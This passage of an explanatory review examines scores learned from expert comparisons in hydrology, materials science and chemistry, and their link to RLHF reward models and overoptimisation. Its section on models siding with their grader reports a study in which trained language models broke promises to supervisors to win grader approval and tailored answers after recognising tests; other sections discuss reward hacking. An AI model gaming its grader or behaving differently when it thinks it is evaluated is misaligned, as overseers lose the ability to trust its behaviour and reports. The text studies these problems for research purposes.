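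An accuracy of 51% is better than the 34% achieved by always giving the most common answer. Most of the errors involve ties. More than a third of the ratings were "equally good" or "equally bad", and the forest recognised only 4% of the "equally good" ratings and 27% of the "equally bad" ones. When participants named a winner, the forest predicted it about 70% of the time and the network about 69%.

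The forest's 51% is also higher than the 43% agreement between individual raters, but this does not make it a better judge than a hydrologist. If 60% of hydrologists prefer one simulation and 40% the other, a program that always predicts the majority's choice is right 60% of the time, but two randomly chosen hydrologists agree only 52% of the time. It is fairer to compare the forest with the 51% for the most common answer, which it equals, though this is still rough because the agreement figures come from the smaller second phase.

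Such noisy answers make a rare pattern hard to detect. Suppose that on 3% of river plots, the same share as for band structures (six of 200 pairs), at least 80% of experts shared a preference that the metrics got wrong. Recognising this pattern perfectly would raise a program's accuracy by only about two percentage points. The network could easily lose that much if it learned the more common patterns less well than the forest did.

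One sign that the network did learn them less well is that it was slightly less accurate than the forest, although in principle it could have calculated all 14 metrics and matched the forest's predictions. The network had to learn what to look for in two years of flow from about 11,000 ratings, while the forest started with measures that hydrologists had developed over decades. Gauch and colleagues mention this difficulty as a possible reason for small differences. A stricter test would give one program the metrics and another both the metrics and the curves, so that any improvement would have to come from something the metrics leave out.

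The plots may also have hidden things that matter to hydrologists. Each curve showed two years of daily flow (730 points) on one screen, so a flood simulated a day late would look almost on time. A hydrologist looking at a single week might weigh that delay heavily. The study therefore shows only what people noticed on plots like these.

Even if the metrics contain all the relevant information, they still have to be combined into a criterion. The forest learned how to combine them from thousands of human answers, and the best combination depended on the question. Kling–Gupta efficiency was the most informative metric for overall and high flows. For low flows, the most informative was Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency calculated on the logarithm of the flow, while a metric designed for low flows contributed little. The forest is therefore a learned criterion with fixed metrics as its inputs. For river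 flow, the study weakens the case for looking beyond existing metrics but supports using comparisons to decide how to combine them.

The band-structure study, by contrast, tested a single score. Okabe and colleagues mention other flat-band measures that depend on how close a band is to the Fermi level and how much of the path it covers. A forest given several of these measures might predict the experts' choices well, but nobody appears to have tried it.

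Some of what the bandwidth score misses would be easy to measure. In the larger set of votes, experts were instructed to look for "a wider flat region near the Fermi level", ideally one isolated from other bands. The bandwidth score doesn't measure isolation, and it accounts for width only through its half-path threshold. The experts also saw energies up to 0.4 eV from the Fermi level, twice the score's range. A score with a wider window and separate terms for width and isolation might reproduce many of the choices that now look like disagreement.

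Okabe and colleagues acknowledge that each of these features is easy to state, but argue that the difficulty is in weighing them against each other, which experts do case by case. This argument supports learning the weights from comparisons, but it doesn't show that a combination of existing measures would fail. The river study's forest also weighs its inputs differently from case to case, because each split in a decision tree can depend on earlier ones.

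The learned score's ranking suggests that the half-path threshold causes much of the disagreement. Okabe and colleagues used the learned score to steer a program that generates crystals, then ranked the 7,958 resulting structures by both that score and the bandwidth score. Of the 796 structures with the highest learned scores, 221 (28%) had no band that qualified for a bandwidth score, compared with 43% of all the structures. Structures with a qualifying band were therefore more likely to rank near the top, but lacking one did not rule a structure out. A simple way to find out how much of the disagreement remains would be to lower the threshold or replace it with a gradual penalty.

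The chemists' study does even less to rule out a combination of existing metrics. Choung and colleagues conclude from the low correlations that their score offers a view of molecules "orthogonal" to what existing software can calculate, but properties that each predict the score weakly can predict it strongly together. If six uncorrelated properties each had a correlation of 0.4 with the learned score, each would explain 16% of its variance, and all six together would explain 96%. Real molecular properties overlap, so the total would be lower, but the individual correlations do not show how much lower. The network also takes standard properties as inputs, so its score may partly be a new combination of them.

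The river and band-structure studies therefore need not conflict. The earlier survey found that hydrologists also disagree with any single formula. The evidence that metrics are enough comes only from letting a program use many of them at once, which the band-structure study did not try. Many metrics together might also account for experts' choices about flat bands, or experts might see features there that no existing metric measures.

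Researchers could also apply each study's test to the other's data. They could train one model on several flat-band measures and another on the full band plots, then compare how well the two models predict the ten experts' choices. With more repeated ratings of the river plots, they could check whether hydrologists who disagree with the forest do so on the same plots more often than difficulty alone would explain. The 589 ratings from the second phase are probably too few for this check.

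### Whether the difference matters for the purpose

The strongest examples of the experts' judgement adding something useful are two known materials that a search based on the bandwidth score would discard. One is KCo₂As₂, which has the same type of structure as a family of iron-based superconductors. Its response to a magnetic field grows as it warms above 100 kelvin, which other researchers have attributed to a flat band. In the calculation that Okabe and colleagues use, this band lies 0.15 eV above the Fermi level, within the score's window, but is flat along only part of the path. The other is CoGa, which has relatively few electron states just below the Fermi level and a band that flattens briefly just above it.

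These examples show that the score's cut-off can reject materials with features that interest physicists. They don't show how often the experts' criterion finds such materials, because the researchers picked these two from thousands of generated structures for illustration. Materials that the bandwidth score ranks highly and the learned score rejects might include interesting cases too.

Okabe and colleagues also examined three new candidates with more detailed calculations. A flat band is promising partly because it can concentrate many electron states near the Fermi level. Before running the calculations, the team decided to count only peaks within 0.15 eV of the Fermi level and more than 1.5 times as high as the average over a wider range. Two candidates, Cr₂HgCl₇ and Ti₂VCoO₈, have peaks that meet this rule, but the bandwidth score also ranks both in its top 35%. Only the learned score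 ranks the third, Zr₂Co₂As₂, highly. The peak reported for its non-magnetic state lies 0.18 eV from the Fermi level, just outside the limit. Three candidates are far too few to compare the two scores, but these calculations don't yet favour the score learned from experts. The researchers describe Zr₂Co₂As₂ as a lead and regard laboratory tests as the next step.

Choung and colleagues came closer to testing usefulness on a large scale. They checked whether their learned score could separate 732 approved drugs, and other compounds that had reached some stage of development, from 8,616 molecules that a computer generated by listing possible combinations of atoms. The score separated the groups well, and QED did not.

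Much of this difference may come from size. The drugs and development compounds are much larger than the computer-generated molecules, and QED tends to give larger molecules lower scores, while the learned score does not. When the researchers left out the larger drugs and development compounds, QED separated the groups well. Both scores did little better than chance for approved drugs with about 17 non-hydrogen atoms, but the learned score did better than QED for molecules with more than 30.

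Chemists also usually have to judge which of several plausible molecules will pass years of testing, rather than choose between an approved drug and a random arrangement of atoms. They learn what a drug looks like partly from existing drugs, so a score based on their choices could be higher for approved drugs without predicting new successes. A harder and more relevant test would compare approved drugs with similar candidates that failed.

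Choung and colleagues deliberately asked the chemists a vague question. The chemists were to imagine an early search for promising compounds, with no disease, biological target or test results specified. This kept the task quick and let them use general intuition, but one chemist may have been thinking about toxicity and another about how hard the molecule would be to make. The researchers call the simplicity of the question a main limitation.

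Participants in the river study were clearly asked which curve matched the observations better, but not which model they would trust for a particular purpose, such as issuing flood warnings or managing a reservoir. Some of a model's faults may not be visible in the curve. *HydroTuring* (2026), a set of 37 tests of whether hydrological models obey physical laws, points out that a score for the flow curve cannot distinguish a model that conserves water from one that loses 15% of it. A person who sees only the curve probably can't either. A flood-forecasting neural network of the same general type as the participants' favourite failed 6 of the 11 tests that could be applied to it. These failures may matter little for tomorrow's flood warning, but they could matter a great deal for estimating how much water a valley will have in a drier climate.

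Metrics can therefore be useful because they measure something people overlook. Koch and Stisen found that complex metrics matched the volunteers' judgements less well than RMSE did, but they still recommend them for diagnosing a model's faults. Some can show, for example, the scale at which a simulated pattern breaks down. Gauch and colleagues likewise accept that a new metric could be valuable for an application even if it records differences that hydrologists can barely see. Agreement with experts is a sensible test of a metric only when there is reason to think experts notice what matters.

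This last premise is the least tested of the four. Only the river study directly tested whether a set of metrics can replace experts' judgement, and none of the three studies measured the practical outcomes of the experts' choices. A direct test would start with cases where the learned criterion and the best combination of existing metrics disagree. Chemists could make and test equal numbers of molecules favoured by each, without knowing which method had chosen them. Hydrologists could do this more cheaply by using each method to pick a model, then counting the past floods each model would have missed and the false alarms it would have raised.

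## How learned criteria relate to reward models

Choung and colleagues used their fitted score to rank existing molecules and to push a molecule generator towards new ones. The same network was a learned evaluator in the first case and a reward model in the second, because there it steered another system.

Developers of language models fit their reward models in the same way. The standard version, as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes it, takes a request and an answer and returns one number. It is fitted with the logistic loss from the river example. The fitted function alone doesn't show whether its developers meant to use it to rank answers or to train a language model.

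Mistakes in a learned score have different effects when the score is used to rank existing molecules than when it is used to train a generator. If the score overrates long molecules, the ranking puts some of them too high, while the generator makes more and more of them.

Reporting a ranking puts no optimisation pressure on the score, because it doesn't change the items. Using the score to choose a few candidates for testing puts some pressure on it, because overrated items are more common among the highest scorers. Steering a frozen generator changes which items it produces, but only among those it could already make. Training a system to maximise the score applies the most pressure, because training changes the system itself and can move it far from where it began.

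Researchers often measure this pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when a system's outputs have the same distribution as before and grows as the two distributions become more different. For picking the highest-scoring of $N$ random outputs, they conventionally use the value $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for the best of 16 and 8.0 for the best of 8,192.

### From human choices to trained models

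In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between short video clips. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied this approach, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models that summarise text.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set out its two usual steps. Developers fit a reward model to preferences, then adjust the language model to maximise

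$$\text{average } r(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly $\pi$ is penalised for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It uses the fact that the objective above has a known best solution, given by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, among others: each answer's original probability, multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

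$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Developers can therefore put this expression into the logistic loss and train the language model directly on the recorded choices. If $\lambda$ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, their scores differ by $\ln 4$, which implies an 80% chance that the first answer is preferred. The trained language model and its starting version together serve as the reward model.

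### Choosing what to test

A laboratory may have a thousand molecules to choose from but be able to test only ten a month. *Scientific Discovery Under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (Wijaya, Lo and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISMS, a method that uses pairwise comparisons to choose which ten to test.

In each round of PRISMS, a ranker that needs little compute compares every untested molecule with all the tested ones and with a few untested ones of similar estimated value. A more accurate ranker then judges up to 100 of these pairs, which PRISMS selects by Fisher information. A Bradley–Terry fit combines all the comparisons. Tested molecules keep their measured values in the fit, so the estimates for the rest are on the same scale as the experimental measurements. The laboratory then tests the ten untested molecules with the highest estimates, and PRISMS uses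 the results in the next round.

The rankings all came from software, not chemists, and the laboratory was simulated using existing measurements. The less accurate ranker combined rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, with two classifiers that the researchers retrained as measurements came in. It was right on about 60% of pairs at first and 68% later. The more accurate ranker was a simulation that looked up the true answer and reversed it 25% of the time.

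Across 14 drug datasets, PRISMS needed 11.1 rounds on average to find five of the ten best molecules. The best competing method with access to the same rankers needed 13.1. A standard method that learned only from measurements needed 19.3, but that comparison is uneven because the simulated ranker gave PRISMS up to 100 extra answers per round based on the true values.

Real rankers may be less helpful than simulated ones. In a small test on three tasks, Wijaya and colleagues replaced the simulated ranker with Claude Opus 5.5. PRISMS's score for how quickly it found the best molecules fell from 0.162 to 0.105, still slightly above the 0.093 that its closest competitor reached with the simulated ranker. Opus did little better than chance on molecules with similar values, and was right about 65% of the time on those whose values were furthest apart.

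Errors in a score do less harm when choosing candidates than when training a generator. A molecule whose predicted score is too high takes up one of ten places in a round, and measuring it then corrects the fit. Training a generator on a score includes no such correction unless someone arranges it.

### Steering a generator without retraining it

Okabe and colleagues used their score for flat bands to steer a crystal generator without retraining it. The generator starts from random noise and turns it into a crystal in many small steps. At each step, the researchers drew 32 possible continuations and favoured those likely to end in a high-scoring crystal. They aimed to multiply each crystal's original probability by $e^r$, where $r$ is its learned score, so that each extra point raises a crystal's probability relative to others by a factor of 2.7. The same reweighting underlies direct preference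 optimisation. It can make rare crystals common, but it can't produce crystals that the generator would never make on its own.

To test the result, the researchers made a guided and an unguided crystal from the same starting noise and showed both band structures to a rater who did not know which was which. The rater preferred the guided crystal in 150 of 231 decided comparisons (65%) and called another 98 ties. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the rate to 60.5%.

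The rater was one of the study's authors. Hiding each crystal's origin prevents deliberate favouritism, but an author may know better than most which features raise the score, and may prefer those features too. With only one rater, the study also can't show whether other experts would prefer the guided crystals.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. The guided crystal was better in 82% of pairs by the learned score itself, in a separate and much larger batch, and in 57% by the bandwidth score. A generator steered towards a score should do best on that score, so the 82% mainly shows that the steering worked. The other two figures are better evidence that the crystals improved.

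The choice of votes may have mattered too. The 65% came from a score fitted to 1,172 votes that had passed a quality check. When the score was fitted to all 3,504 votes, the guided crystals won only 54.7% of decisive comparisons (95% interval 48% to 61%), which is consistent with an even split. This interval slightly overlaps the one for the 65% result, so the difference is only weak evidence that the smaller, quality-checked set of votes works better than the full set.

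Okabe and colleagues also retrained the generator using a version of direct preference optimisation for this type of model. This version approximates the probability of a finished crystal, which is too hard to calculate exactly. The generator retrained on the checked votes won 60.5% of 76 decisive comparisons, and the one retrained on all votes won 55% of 80. These are too few comparisons to tell which approach is better.

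In a second experiment, the researchers replaced human judgements with preferences generated from a formula, the highest frequency of a crystal's acoustic vibrations, and fitted a score to them. Crystals guided by that score beat unguided ones on the original formula in 75% of 600 pairs, even when any crystal that was invalid or that the formula could not score counted as a loss. This kind of steering can therefore improve crystals on the criterion behind the comparisons as well as on the fitted score. The guided crystals also had much lighter atoms, with a median average atomic mass of 51 against 85, as expected when favouring high frequencies. A user who needed heavy elements would have to add that requirement.

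### Why selecting a high score also selects error

Suppose the learned score of a molecule is its true quality plus an error:

$$S = Q + E$$

Let $Q$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The better molecule then has the higher score in 75% of random pairs. The highest score among 100 molecules is 3.55 on average, but only half of that is quality. The other half is error, because a molecule is more likely to come top if its score overstates its quality. A perfect evaluator would have found a molecule with an average quality of 2.51 instead of 1.77.

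In this version, selecting from more candidates always raises true quality, though by less than it raises the score. Quality falls only if the errors are especially bad among the highest scores. Suppose one molecule in a thousand has a structure unlike any the chemists compared. It scores 10, but its true quality is −3.

| Candidates to choose from | Average score of the pick | Average quality of the pick | Average quality if there were no strange molecules |
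|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −1.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −3.0 | 2.7 |

Researchers call it overoptimisation when a score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped rising or begun to fall. An ordinary held-out test would hardly reveal the problem. Strange molecules appear in only 0.2% of random pairs, so they lower the score's accuracy on those pairs from 75% to about 74.9%.

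The problem can be worse during training than the table suggests, because a generator can learn to make strange molecules far more often than one time in a thousand. Choung and colleagues met this problem when they used their score to drive a generator. Scores had stayed within about 9 points of zero on the molecules they had studied, and they found it useful to constrain or stop the optimisation near that limit. Otherwise, the generator produced odd and sometimes chemically invalid molecules. They think it was exploiting the score on kinds of molecules absent from the network's training data.

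The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference methods, which do without a separate reward model, also overoptimise, sometimes before completing one pass through the training data.

### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the first systematic measurements of what happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward model. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled. As they optimised harder against a small model, the large model's score for the policy's outputs at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, then levelled off or fell. They found no simple rule for how this relationship depended on the number of training comparisons.

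Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their simplified theory, the average gain in quality from using the comparisons is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of answers that suit a given request. The logarithm appears because extremes are rare. The best of $N$ normally distributed answers lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average. With $M$ comparisons, annotators can have seen at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the request, and in this theory nobody can do better than pick the best of those.

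As a rule of thumb, ten times as many comparisons can support choosing from about ten times as many candidates, because the divergence from picking the best of $N$ answers is close to $\ln N - 1$. Choosing from more candidates than that brings little benefit and a greater risk of overoptimisation.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests, and the researchers recorded the highest gain among these selections, as measured by the large model.

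That peak rose with the number of comparisons, $M$, but ever more slowly. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40%. The exact shape is less certain, since a curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0% and fit slightly better when the labels contained random errors. For the two larger reward models, with error-free labels, the square-root curve fit significantly better.

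The experiment does not fully match the theory. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair, but a reward model is meant to generalise to new answers. The researchers also added data by adding new requests, so part of the gain may come from covering more topics. No human judged the answers, and no language model was trained on the scores. Aouad and colleagues name both as next steps. Their formula gives only an upper limit, which levels off as $K$ grows, so it can't predict how far quality will fall if developers set $K$ too high.

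### Whether good ranking makes good training

The evidence mostly supports using a score that ranks held-out items well for mild selection, though this does not establish that the score can train a system. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on a benchmark where most sections require picking the one good answer out of four. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from a language model on a range of other tasks. The benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the picks at 0.87.

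The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a language model by proximal policy optimisation, a common method for the second step of RLHF. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results, provided they suited the model being trained. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not help at all because they had been built from a different base model than the language model. Results were also worse when a reward model had learned from different kinds of requests than those used to train the language model. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

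In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two language models as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Each judge supplied the reward for training a copy of the same smaller model. The reward rose steadily under both judges. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, but the quality of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

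RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B both write out their reasons before choosing, so Lai and colleagues checked whether those reasons were sound. On the human preferences in HelpSteer3, the reasons did not match a reference explanation in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. For example, a judge might rightly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a bad presentation, but give its bulleted list as the reason. A model trained by that judge can learn to write lists without the sympathy.

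This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two judges can't establish it. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the model in training, and Malik and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could help. Lai and colleagues then obtained better evidence by training new judges from the same starting models, rewarding some for any correct choice and others only for correct choices backed by sound reasons. The second group was as accurate as the first or slightly more so, gave far fewer unsound reasons, and produced better models when used for training.

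A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be poor for training. Suppose a language model nearly always gives one of two answers, and very rarely a third, terrible one. A reward model that scores them 0.90, 0.89 and −1 ranks all three correctly, but it barely separates the two likely answers, so it provides almost no training signal. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow whenever the scores of a model's likely answers have low variance. Their lower bound on training time becomes ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller. In extreme cases, a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality more slowly than a very inaccurate one. Since likely answers differ between language models, a reward model that works well for training one may work badly for another.

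The assumption therefore holds reasonably well when a score is used to choose among a modest number of existing items, but it does not hold in general for training. A benchmark averages over a fixed set of pairs, while training depends on how the score rates one system's outputs as that system changes.

### Models that side with their grader

In the examples so far, the generator overoptimises by finding high scores through trial and error, which requires no understanding. A capable language model may also learn what its grader rewards and act on that knowledge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

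A model that acts to get its grader's approval is hard to detect, because it behaves just like one that pursues its developers' aims as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what the model believes. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task but OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

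A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time in the same two cases. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions sided with the grader against users or developers more often, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

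The documents described an automated grader rather than a score learned from human choices, and the models had not been through the safety training that normally precedes release. The study therefore doesn't show that training on a learned criterion has the same effect. A crystal generator has no beliefs about who is grading it, so it is not at risk in this way. But the results add a concern for language models. Even if every score during training were accurate, a reward-seeking model could behave differently once it believed that nobody was grading it or that the grader rewarded something else.

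### Fresh comparisons, limits and separate evaluators

One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the system changes. In the toy example, strange molecules make up one in a thousand of the original candidates, but 63% of the picks when the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates is picked each time. Chemists who compare those picks with ordinary molecules would notice the problem almost at once, and refitting the score to their choices would lower the strange molecules' scores. The next weakness may be harder to find. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain. Fresh comparisons also take expert time, which a learned score was meant to save.

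Developers can also limit the optimisation, with a KL penalty, a cap on the score, or an early stop like the one that Choung and colleagues used. These measures take little extra work and need no new judgements, but they restrict good changes along with bad ones. A KL penalty penalises a move towards better molecules as much as an equally large move towards strange ones. The right limit also depends on where true quality peaks, and developers can't find that point from the learned score because it is still rising there.

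Finding the peak requires an evaluator that was not used in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system against held-out human judgements, along with safety tests and prompts designed to provoke failures. Okabe and colleagues used a blinded rater and a bandwidth score for this purpose. Without them, the 82% from the learned score would have been the only measure of success.

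A separate evaluator helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training score. A second network fitted to the same experts' choices may overrate the same strange molecules. Even a good evaluator becomes less reliable if developers consult it often and keep whichever version of the system it scores highest, because this also favours versions that it overrates. Developers can avoid this by keeping one set of judgements for a single final check.

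Reward-seeking models are harder to check because they may also try to earn a high score from the separate evaluator. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test of reward-seeking and chose the answer they predicted the testers would prefer. The researchers therefore instilled beliefs by training the models on documents rather than stating the beliefs in the prompt, so anyone repeating the test must be able to retrain copies of the model.

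## Shared standards, noise and the habits of individual annotators

Fresh comparisons and separate evaluators help only if people's choices reflect the quality that matters, and annotators also choose items for other reasons. Suppose a hydrologist prefers the late flood to the flat line. The choice could have any of five sources:

| Source | What it might be here | Would the hydrologist choose the same way again? | Would other hydrologists? |
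|---|---|---|---|
| Shared criterion | A forecast should warn of floods | Yes | Yes |
| Random error | The hydrologist misread the plot | Often not | Only by chance |
| Group difference | Flood forecasters care about peaks, reservoir managers about volume | Yes | Those in the same group |
| Idiosyncrasy | This hydrologist distrusts smooth curves | Yes | No |
| Shared bias | A jagged curve catches everyone's eye | Yes | Yes |

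Agreement helps to distinguish a shared criterion from random error, because annotators who share a criterion agree more often than annotators who choose at random. A shared bias also makes annotators consistent with themselves and with each other, so agreement cannot be used to distinguish it from a shared criterion.

### When one annotator supplies most of the votes

Suppose five hydrologists compare pairs of forecasts. In every pair, forecast A gets the peak right and forecast B gets the total volume right. One hydrologist judges 600 pairs and always picks A. The other four judge 100 pairs each and always pick B.

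One of the five hydrologists cast 600 of the 1,000 votes, all for A, while the other four prefer B. A fit that ignores who voted puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in log-odds, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.53. That interval is too narrow because it treats the votes as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, when 600 of them express one person's preference.

Giving each hydrologist the same total weight reverses the result. A's share falls to one fifth, and B leads by ln 4 = 1.39.

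Another option is to model the difference between A and B for annotator $j$ as $d + u_j$, where $d$ is common to everyone and $u_j$ is a personal shift. Since each hydrologist always votes the same way, the fit needs a penalty to keep the shifts finite. With a penalty of $u_j^2/8$, the common difference puts B ahead by 3.0. The fit also estimates that the first hydrologist prefers A by 5.6 and that each of the others prefers B by 5.2, so it can predict all five people's next choices. A very strong penalty, though, forces the shifts to zero and brings back the pooled answer.

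Neither correction shows who is right, because the first hydrologist may be the only one who has ever issued a flood warning. Five people are too few to represent a profession. If four out of five randomly chosen hydrologists prefer B, the 95% interval for the share of all hydrologists who prefer B is 28% to 99%, and more votes from the same five people would not narrow it.

### Repeating pairs and comparing annotators

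Researchers can measure random error by showing annotators the same pair more than once, as the Novartis pilots did. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user. It reports that when ten participants were asked again after three days, they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons.

If each answer has an independent chance $e$ of going against the person's settled preference, two answers match with probability

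$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

A match rate of 68% implies that $e$ is 0.2. A model that matched these people's settled preferences perfectly would therefore predict only about 80% of their recorded answers, or fewer if some pairs were harder than others.

Participants repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. The sample had only about 29 slight preferences, so the gap could be due to chance. Still, the paper uses only strong preferences to test its models, which makes the test labels more reliable but excludes close comparisons.

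Annotators can give inconsistent answers without making a mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, where one person gave different scores to identical answers. One annotator scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. Of 44 such cases, the paper attributes 14 to preferences that people constructed on the spot, one to a genuine preference that changed, and the rest to people having no real opinion or to the way the survey measured preferences. Letting annotators record a tie might help when they have no opinion, but asking them to take more care would not.

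Several annotators also need to judge the same pairs, because repeated judgements by one annotator cannot show whether others share a stable preference. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five evaluators compared replies written to counter a claim, and each received a separate set of 170 pairs per claim. This covered more pairs but ruled out a direct check of agreement between evaluators.

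Between 83% and 89% of each evaluator's choices fitted the ranking that those same choices implied. But random choices would also fit some ranking fairly well, because there were 130 replies per claim and each reply appeared in only 2.6 of an evaluator's pairs on average. In 11 of the 45 combinations of evaluator, claim and quality measure, the evaluator's consistency was not significantly better than random. In the other 34, the evaluator could have been following either a common standard or a personal habit. Having all the evaluators judge the same few dozen pairs would have helped to tell these apart.

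### Telling the model who the annotator is

If annotators have stable habits, a model should predict judgements better when given each annotator's identity. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* using three datasets of language exercises. Paid workers had written the exercises rather than compared items, but the same checks work for comparisons.

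Adding the worker's identity to a model's input raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger set of logical inference exercises. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be due to chance. A model could also often recognise a worker from the writing alone. For the five most productive workers on CommonsenseQA, it achieved F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

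Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples from workers who were absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for five groups of absent workers than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped for about half the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on questions from workers absent from the training data because those questions were harder. They moved between 10% and 30% of one worker's questions into the training data, while keeping its total size the same. Accuracy on that worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so unfamiliar habits explained much of the difficulty. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, perhaps because that dataset had far more examples and relied less on a few prolific workers.

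A random split of pairwise choices puts each annotator's votes in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well partly by learning personal habits. Testing only on annotators who are absent from the training set removes that advantage. It can also help distinguish a preference shared by a group from one person's habit. If reservoir managers as a group care about volume, a model trained on some managers' choices should predict those of others, but learning one manager's distrust of smooth curves will not help it predict anyone else's choices.

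### Surface features that sway everyone

Testing on held-out annotators does not reveal a bias that all annotators share. Length, layout and position are likely causes of such a bias because everyone notices them quickly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people rating the similarity of two chatbot answers agreed more about form than about meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for form and 0.33 for meaning.

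The measure may explain part of that gap, since alpha tends to be low when ratings vary little. Two people's ratings of meaning were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time, almost as often as their ratings of form (84.1%). They were also judging similarity rather than quality. Even so, the result suggests a risk in learning from comparisons. If annotators respond to both form and meaning but agree more about form, keeping only the pairs on which they agree will give form more influence over the learned score.

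Position is the easiest of these features to test because researchers can swap the items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly gave 29 evaluation tasks to two older OpenAI models acting as judges. Both changed their verdict in about 14% of repeats on average, but never did so on roughly a third of the tasks. One, GPT-4o-mini, also favoured the answer labelled A on 72% of the tasks, more than chance would explain.

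As the Chatbot Arena comparisons showed, length is harder to separate from quality, because more detail usually takes more words. An analyst can add a length bonus to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + c\,(L_A - L_B)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the length of an answer and $c$ measures how much annotators favour length. Ranking answers by $r$ alone removes the bonus for length. But if longer answers are more informative, $c$ includes some of the value of that information, and removing the bonus penalises thorough answers.

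Researchers can more clearly separate a preference for length from a preference for detail by padding an answer without adding detail, then having annotators compare the two versions. If annotators consistently prefer the padded version, its content cannot be the reason. For river flow, the equivalent would be to draw the same forecast with a thicker line or on a different vertical scale.

### Removing annotators who disagree

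Many studies exclude annotators who seem unreliable. In the band-structure study, Okabe and colleagues checked some of the training votes by excluding any expert who, over at least 30 comparisons, agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. This removed one expert.

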